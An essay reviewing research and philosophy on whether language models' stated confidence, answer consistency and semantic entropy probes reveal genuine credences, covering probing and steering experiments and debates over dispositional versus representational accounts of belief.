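When a model says that it is 90 per cent sure, the number might estimate the chance that its answer is right, or it might reflect how ready the model is to stand by the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran measured

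gap = AUROC for predicting the later decision − AUROC for predicting correctness

The gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. It was close to zero for confidence computed from the probability of the chosen option.

Stated confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. This happens if a model abstains whenever its rating falls below some threshold. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed from the ratings everything that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the later decision to answer or abstain in all eight combinations of four non-reasoning models and two datasets (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The test assumes that the option probabilities capture nearly all of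 the evidence about correctness in the ratings. This is plausible for these models because the probabilities predicted correctness much better than the ratings did.

Semantic entropy is more like the option probabilities than the ratings, because when each option is a single token with its own meaning, the entropy over the options is the semantic entropy. A semantic entropy probe may therefore not read the same state that the model uses to report its confidence.

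In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe on the hidden states just after the answer predicted whether the model would later stand by that answer with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the last token of the question, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. On these questions, most of the information about whether the model would stand by its answer appeared after it had answered, so a pre-answer probe could not read it.

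Kumaran also steered the model just before its second decision, using one direction that separated high from low stated confidence and another that separated high from low option probability. Both directions still affected abstention after Kumaran removed from each the part it shared with the other. The result for option probability is some of the best evidence that a model uses information about its own distribution over answers. But both directions came from states after the answer, so we can learn little from it about the state before the answer.

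### Hedging and semantic entropy

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared semantic entropy with the doubt a model expresses in words. They had another model rate how uncertain each answer sounded, from "Bournemouth" to "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". They then averaged the hidden states at the last token of questions with uncertain-sounding answers and subtracted the same average for questions with assertive answers. In three models, adding this vector made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain.

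Hedging and semantic entropy were only loosely related. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Many wrong answers had high entropy but assertive wording. On some other questions, the model consistently declined to answer, which sounds uncertain but gives low entropy.

Ji and colleagues used the mismatch to reduce confident errors. When their detector flagged an answer as probably wrong, they pushed the model along the hedging direction, with a strength that depended on how far its semantic entropy exceeded its expressed uncertainty. They also tried random vectors of the same strength. These are the percentages of answers from Llama-3.1-8B that were wrong but sounded confident:

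| Dataset | No steering | Random vector | Hedging direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| NQ Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

Random vectors produced about three quarters of the improvement on TriviaQA and between a third and two fifths of it on the other two datasets. The effect on wording was much more specific to the hedging direction. On NQ Open, the average expressed uncertainty of wrong answers was 0.37 without steering, 0.38 with a random vector and 0.54 with the hedging direction. The direction therefore controls hedging, but almost any steering vector would produce some of the reduction in confident errors.

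After steering, hedging was more strongly correlated with semantic entropy. But the researchers' program set the strength of each push according to the entropy, so the stronger correlation doesn't show that the model had started to use its own entropy. The method also worked, usually somewhat less well, when the program took the entropy from a probe at the last token of the question. In that version, the program uses the probe's information, but the program is outside the model.

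### Steering along the probe's own direction

No one appears to have steered a model along a semantic entropy probe's direction and measured the semantic entropy of the resulting answers. In the nearest test, Asvin G. and Lindsey pushed a model's states along the curve for next-token entropy. This had little effect on the model's output in 16 test contexts. If the output entropy depended on this representation, it should have risen roughly one for one with the entropy they pushed towards. Pushing towards averages of states grouped by surprise did move the output entropy by about as much as the targets implied, so the method can work.

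Despite the negative result, the model may still use its representation of entropy. That representation could lead it to hedge or abstain when its answers would vary widely, without affecting how much they vary. A test of use therefore has to measure both the variation in answers and how often the model hedges or abstains.

Researchers could run such a test on questions with moderate semantic entropy, so that the entropy can rise or fall. They would push the state at the pre-answer position along the probe's weights, along the difference between the average states for high-entropy and low-entropy questions, and along perhaps twenty random directions, scaling the pushes so that their side effects are equal. For each push, they would sample fifty answers at a temperature of 1 without filters and group them by meaning. The prompt should ask for a best guess, because a push that made the model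 say "I don't know" every time would reduce the entropy to zero.

If pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction raised semantic entropy, that alone would be weak evidence that the model uses the information, since damaging the state can also scatter the answers. The evidence would be stronger if the opposite push lowered the entropy and left the most common answer unchanged. The push might also act like a change of temperature by shrinking or widening the gaps between all the logits. Some questions have plausible answers that share a first token, such as San Francisco and San Diego. If the push changed how often the model gave each city while "San" remained certain, first-token entropy could not explain the change.

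To measure hedging separately, the researchers would supply the same written answer in every condition and ask the model how sure it is, or let it choose between answering and looking the answer up. There are four possible results:

| Does the spread of answers change? | Does hedging change? | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model does not use what lies along this direction |
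| Yes | No | The direction helps set the spread, but hedging does not depend on it |
| No | Yes | The model has something like a gauge of its own spread |
| Yes | Yes | Both depend on the direction, or the push affects each separately |

The first result would not be conclusive, because the model might hold the same information along other directions or at other positions. The others could be misleading if the push produced states that never occur on ordinary questions, so the researchers should keep the states within their normal range. They could also erase the direction, as *The Confidence Manifold* did for correctness. If the model normally uses the information to hedge, erasing the direction should weaken the link between its hedging and its semantic entropy across questions.

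## Would an internal state of this kind be a credence?

Even if every experiment proposed so far succeeded, it would still be an open question whether the probe had found a credence. Success would mean that a linear probe predicts semantic entropy from the hidden state at the end of the question, that no predictor given only the text can match it, that first-token entropy can't explain its accuracy, and that pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction makes the model hedge. Whether the state is a credence depends on what it represents and on what a credence is, which philosophers dispute.

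### Three readings of a successful probe

A model might name David Fincher as the director of Fight Club in six answers out of ten, and a probe might correctly predict that the model's answers will vary.

The hidden state contains features that correlate with varied answers, such as signs that the film is obscure. The probe may combine these into a forecast that exists nowhere in the model, much as a sailor forecasts a storm from the colour of the sky.

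Alternatively, the probe may detect a self-forecast. In that case, the model computes something like an estimate of how much its own answers will vary, and later layers can use that estimate.

The state may instead be about the world. It would then represent different degrees of confidence in different claims about the film, say 0.6 for Fincher and 0.3 for Tarantino. The answers would vary because the model's confidence is divided, and the probe would detect that division.

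A high AUROC is consistent with all three readings. Steering could count against the outside-predictor reading by showing that the model uses the information the probe picks up. But the model might still hedge either because it forecasts that its answers will vary or because it is unsure who directed the film, and the state would be a credence about the film only in the second case.

### What a credence is about

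Philosophers have argued over a closely related question, whether a credence is a thought about a probability. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses Amy, who is 50 per cent confident that her package has arrived. If her credence is a belief that the probability of its arrival is 50 per cent, that probability can't be objective chance. The package has either arrived or not, so the chance is already 0 or 100 per cent, and Amy knows this.

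It can't be her own degree of confidence either. Lennertz cites two objections. David Christensen argues that this account is circular, since it explains Amy's credence as a belief that she has that credence. Patrick Maher argues that it gets the subject matter wrong, because a belief about Amy's confidence is about her mind, whereas her credence is about a package.

Maher's objection applies equally to a forecast of one's own answers. A forecast that a model would name Fincher six times in ten is about the model, and it could be perfect even if Fincher had nothing to do with the film. A model might hold such a forecast with some degree of confidence, which could be a credence about its own answers.

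The entropy of a person's credences can also differ from the entropy they forecast for their own answers. One of Lennertz's examples uses the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1, whose last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. Someone who hasn't worked it out might have a credence of 0.25 in each digit, which gives an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The same person could be sure that they would get the same digit every time they worked it out, so their forecast for the entropy of their answers would be zero.

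Lennertz thinks that credences may still be thoughts about evidential probability, the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. The prime number is a problem for this view too. Suppose Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the number's last digit is 1 or 3. What she knows already determines the digit, so she realises that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, yet her credence is 0.5. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept a probability of 0.5 when deciding what to do, without believing it. Similarly, a diner who keeps calculating a tip as $45 and then $55 might settle on $50, knowing that it is wrong. Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance is itself a credence or only makes Amy act as if she had one.

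On the self-forecast reading, a model might still treat its forecast as a guide to the facts, for example by looking up the director whenever it expects its answers to disagree. The forecast would then influence its decisions much as a credence does, but it would not be one. Even if acceptance can be a credence, the model would have to accept that Fincher is 60 per cent likely to be the director. The forecast would only be its reason for accepting this, so a probe that read the forecast would not show that the model had accepted it.

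### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street ask what researchers mean when they ascribe credences to language models, whether such credences exist, and whether current methods can measure them.

Their semantic claim is that researchers who ascribe confidence to a model generally mean it literally. Researchers ascribe confidence in claims about films and capital cities, not just in which token comes next, so "the model is 90 per cent confident" is hard to read as shorthand for a token probability. Many also want models to be honest, not just to produce useful probabilities by whatever means, and they point out that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Kossen and colleagues' phrase "uncertainty over semantic meanings" is harder to classify, because it applies to any model whose answers vary in meaning, whether or not the model has credences.

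Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that credences in language models are plausible but unproven. By a credence they mean a mental state that helps cause behaviour, the same kind of state that people have, though realised differently in a computer. The best argument for such states would be that they explain what models can do, such as keeping track of a simulated environment. Keeling and Street find it suggestive that probes can distinguish true statements from false ones, but they see two problems with this evidence. First, the probes would work just as well if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Second, even a belief-like representation might not attach degrees of confidence to propositions. The second problem is worse for a semantic entropy probe, because questions with very different likely answers can have the same entropy.

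Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to measure them. Of the methods they examine, they are most hopeful about answer consistency. Temperature and sampling filters can distort the shares of different answers, but researchers can avoid this by sampling at a temperature of 1 without filters. No known mechanism guarantees that signs of a model's credences reliably show up in its answers, though Keeling and Street leave open that someone may find one.

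### Does the probe supply the missing mechanism?

A full mechanism would require a credence about the film to shape the hidden state, and the hidden state to shape the answers. The hidden state does shape the answers, since the model computes at least its first token from the pre-answer state. The probe shows that this state also carries information about how much the answers will vary in meaning.

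We can't learn from the probe whether the variation in a model's answers reflects its credences, because the probe's training labels come from those answers. One model's answers could vary exactly as its credences do, while another model could have been trained further to vary its answers because users like variety. A probe could predict semantic entropy equally well in both.

Researchers would need a measure of confidence that doesn't come from the same answers to establish the first link. They could let the model choose between answering for a reward and looking the answer up for a smaller one. Suppose new evidence about the film changed the hidden state, the choice and the answer shares together, and blocking the change in the hidden state prevented the other two changes. That would look much more like the mechanism Keeling and Street want. Kossen and colleagues' experiment with added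 passages introduced new evidence but had no separate measure of confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration comes closer. If pretraining penalises a model whenever its answer shares differ from its accuracy, there is reason to expect the shares to carry information about the facts. But calibration is a property of many answers, not of each one. A base model might name Fincher 60 per cent of the time because it has learned that 60 per cent of writers would. It could then be well calibrated, if writers' agreement tracks how often they are right, even though it had learned only what writers say.

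### Whose probability does a probe report?

Even a probe trained on true and false statements may not reveal what a model believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann used Azaria and Mitchell's method to rebuild such probes for LLaMA 30b. The probes did well on topics absent from their training data, but on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of the six did worse than chance. Further training on 550 negated sentences about companies, along with the original version of every test sentence, didn't help much. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

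They had no more success with a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, by minimising

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability for the statement and p⁻ the one for its negation. The probes had a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, and some of them had only learned to detect which sentence contained the negation.

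The formula also shows why a probe's probabilities need not match the model's. The loss is 0.16 if the probe gives 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 if it gives 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values however unsure the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann argue more generally that training penalises only the probe for its probabilities, so they can't simply be the language model's credences.

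A semantic entropy probe's output also depends on the mix of questions used to train it. Suppose half of the training questions have high entropy, and the probe gives a new question a probability of 0.5. If researchers retrained it on a mix in which only a tenth of the questions had high entropy, the constant b in its formula would fall by about ln 9, or 2.2, and the same question would get 0.1. The language model and its hidden state would not have changed, so neither number can be the model's degree of confidence.

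### Four standards for a belief-like state

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a general method for finding beliefs inside a model. Researchers pick a candidate internal state, list what beliefs do, and check whether the state does these things. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give such a list in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

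Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right where we would expect the model to know the answer. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein require a good score on a strictly proper scoring rule, under which someone expects the best score only by reporting their actual credence. Under the Brier score, for example, someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they report 0.7, but 0.30 if they report 1.

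To score the semantic entropy probe in this way, we have to decide whether its output is about the claim that the model's answers will vary or the claim that its usual answer is wrong. The probe may score well on the first claim, but this is accuracy about the model. The evidence is weaker for the second. The probe does predict errors, but most studies measure this with the AUROC, which is not a proper scoring rule.

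Coherence means that related claims get related degrees of confidence. A credence of 0.9 that Fincher directed Fight Club should come with a credence of 0.1 that he didn't. Entropy can't satisfy or violate this requirement, because it has the same value for 0.9 and 0.1. But other rules apply to entropy if all the answers come from a single distribution. If the entropy is 0.90 for the film's director and 0.50 for its year, the entropy for a question that asks for both must be between 0.90 and 1.40. Researchers could check whether the predictions of a probe trained on entropy values stay within such limits.

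Herrmann and Levinstein also expect the same result when a sentence is reworded. Keeling and Street note that models can give different output probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". If rewording a question also changes how much a model's answers vary, a probe cannot both predict that variation correctly and give the same result for both wordings.

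Uniformity means that one way of decoding the state works across many subjects. Semantic entropy probes do fairly well on this, since their ability to predict errors usually carried over to new datasets better than that of correctness probes. Models may represent truth less uniformly. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was different for negated statements. But success across subjects doesn't favour a credence over a self-forecast or an outside prediction, because signs that a question is hard might also work in many subjects.

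Use means that the state helps determine the model's output in a way that is appropriate for a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between taking an umbrella and a newspaper out in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should choose the newspaper. More hedging would be weaker evidence of a credence, because a self-forecast could produce it too. If the hidden state contains a credence that Fincher directed a particular film, changing that credence should also affect what the model says about his other films or his style, wherever those answers depend on his having directed this one. For semantic entropy probes, even the effect on hedging is unknown.

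In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested for belief-like representations using all four standards. They trained linear probes on hidden states and on the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. When the training data were diverse, the direction that marked truth was consistent across topics. The results were especially good for single attention heads.

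Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes towards propositions on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays a suitable role. Their findings make it more plausible that a model has attitudes for its answers to express. But they probe for truth, and a semantic entropy probe could detect something else even in a model that represents truth well.

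Researchers could combine the two kinds of probe by giving a truth probe each candidate answer as a statement ("Fincher directed Fight Club", "Tarantino directed Fight Club"), rescaling its outputs to add up to 1, and computing their entropy. If this entropy predicted the model's semantic entropy better than first-token entropy did, that would be evidence that the answers vary because the model's confidence is divided among these claims. The comparison would need to include questions where the model has learned the facts but its answers still vary.

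### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

Coherence is a reasonable standard only if a model's states ought to be coherent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that some models meet this condition and others don't. They distinguish irrational things, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from arational things, such as a toaster, to which rational norms don't apply.

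Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. If someone falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant, the belief is defective because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with merely imagining it. Pretraining, however, adjusts a model's internal states to predict text. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text best, the states that made up this picture would be correct by the standard of pretraining. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only ordinary pretraining generally has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world. Its training text is also full of contradictions, so there is no reason why the model should be coherent.

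Later training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, truth can become part of the purpose of its states. Perception through a camera, or pretraining on text selected for its truth, might do the same. Hofweber and colleagues recognise a difficulty with rewards, since human raters reward what they think is true, which may be false.

If a model aims at truth, the usual argument for coherent credences applies. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. One of the two is true and the other is false, so the model's total Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty would be 0.50 whichever was true. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones with a lower penalty whatever the facts are.

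For this argument, Hofweber and colleagues need a definition of a model's credence. They ask the model whether a claim p is the case, and compute

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

where assent includes "yes", "sure" and every other way of agreeing. If the probability of assent is 0.6 and that of dissent is 0.2, the credence is 0.75. This is nearly the same as a principle that Keeling and Street reject. They object that it ignores replies such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the claim, and that there is no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent chance of "yes" with a 12 per cent chance of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose. They regard "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the speaker's own confidence, and they want to be able to check whether the comment matches the credence. This explains why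 they exclude "quite sure", but it is less convincing for "probably", which doesn't contain a plain assertion of p.

Their definition also shows that an estimate of a model's credence depends heavily on the question asked. A model that names Fincher in 60 per cent of its answers when asked who directed the film might still say "yes" 95 per cent of the time when asked whether he did. Its credence would then be about 0.95, although its answers to the open question suggest 0.6. A semantic entropy probe trained on open questions would predict the spread of the answers that gave the lower figure.

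If Hofweber and colleagues are right, it is awkward to read credences from answer shares. Nakkiran and colleagues found that these shares match accuracy best in base models, which on Hofweber and colleagues' view generally have no beliefs. The match is often poor after training that rewards preferred answers, the kind of training that might give a model beliefs.

But the argument about base models is open to doubt. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that what a process selects for doesn't determine how the resulting system works. Evolution selected people for reproductive success and, as a result, they track the truth in some areas. Similarly, a model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that being useful for prediction is different from having truth as a standard. They would then have to explain why human beliefs have that standard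 even though evolution selected for reproduction.

### If the answers themselves make up the credence

Perhaps a credence doesn't have to be a separate state behind the answers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two closely related views on which it doesn't. For an interpretationist, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is sufficiently complex and they best explain it, and its internal workings are not directly relevant. For a dispositionalist, believing something is being disposed to behave as if it were true. This extends naturally to degrees of belief, so a tendency to name Fincher in 60 per cent of answers would be at least part of having a credence of 0.6. The probe would then measure the model's credences indirectly, by predicting the answers that constitute them.

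The best argument for this view is that human credences may work in a similar way. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, treats a subjective probability as a tendency to draw certain samples from an internal model of how things come about, so the mind doesn't have to store a number such as 0.6. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that the brain may approximate calculations with probabilities by sampling, without representing the probabilities explicitly. If that is enough for a person to have a credence, it is hard to say why a language model should need more. Icard's view isn't purely behavioural, though, because it requires the samples to come from an internal model.

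*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the variation in a model's answers comes from random decoding, not from uncertainty about the world. A dispositionalist can answer that the random draw only reveals probabilities the model has already computed. At temperature 1 without filters, the decoder samples from those probabilities unchanged.

A more serious problem follows from the paper's definition of credence, which places all of a model's credences on a single set of possible states of the world, so that they constrain one another. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that Fincher alone directed the film can't coherently have a credence of 0.55 that Tarantino did, however the question is put. A model's answers to separate prompts need not fit together in this way. The model might name Tarantino in 30 per cent of its answers to the open question but say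 "yes" 55 per cent of the time when asked directly whether he directed the film.

A careful dispositionalist would therefore look at the model's behaviour across many prompts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single hidden number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found that highly capable models can usefully be described as having beliefs, and that this method generally predicted the responses of more capable models better. This is good evidence that strong models, at least, have credences in the dispositional sense. Researchers could still test directly whether one question's answer shares match the number inferred from many prompts.

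If the dispositional view is correct, several earlier objections to the probe no longer apply, because it wouldn't matter whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads or whether the probe has privileged information. A predictor based only on Wikipedia page views would measure the model's credences just as well if it predicted the answers equally well. But the hidden state would then have no special status, and the probe would still measure only how divided the model's confidence is, not which answer it favours.

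### If a credence must be an internal representation

On the representational view, the same answers can have different causes, and only some of these causes are credences. Suppose two models each name Fincher in 60 per cent of their answers. One is unsure who directed the film. The other is sure it was Fincher, but its operator has told it to give a wrong name in 40 per cent of its replies, to supply decoys for a quiz. Their answers might be indistinguishable, yet it seems wrong to attribute the same credence to both. Keeling and Street hold that a credence must help explain behaviour, which a summary of that behaviour can't do.

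On this view, the hidden state would have to represent a particular claim, such as that Fincher directed Fight Club, attach a degree of confidence to it, and affect the model's other reasoning and choices accordingly. A semantic entropy probe doesn't show any of this. If its training set contained both kinds of prompt, it would learn to give the same output for the doubtful model and the one with the quiz instruction, because their labels would be the same. A more revealing test would train the probe only on ordinary questions and apply it to prompts with the instruction. If its output stayed low although the answers varied, that would suggest it was detecting doubt about the film, whereas a rise would suggest it was predicting the spread of answers.

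A dispositionalist can reply that the two models do behave differently if we look beyond one question. If the operator withdrew the instruction, or offered a reward for the right name, the second model would choose Fincher every time. People also ascribed degrees of confidence to one another long before anyone could look inside a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They recommend looking inside language models mainly because researchers have complete access to the internals but little behaviour to go on. This reason is weaker for models that work as agents, because they also choose what to look up and when to stop, which gives researchers more behaviour to observe.

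Even if no credence is found in the pre-answer state, the model might still have one. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish standing representations, which a model stores in its weights, from those that are active while it processes a prompt. A person can be fairly confident for years about who directed a film without thinking about it. A model might likewise store a credence in its weights that becomes active only when it starts to write a name, after the position where the probe reads the state.
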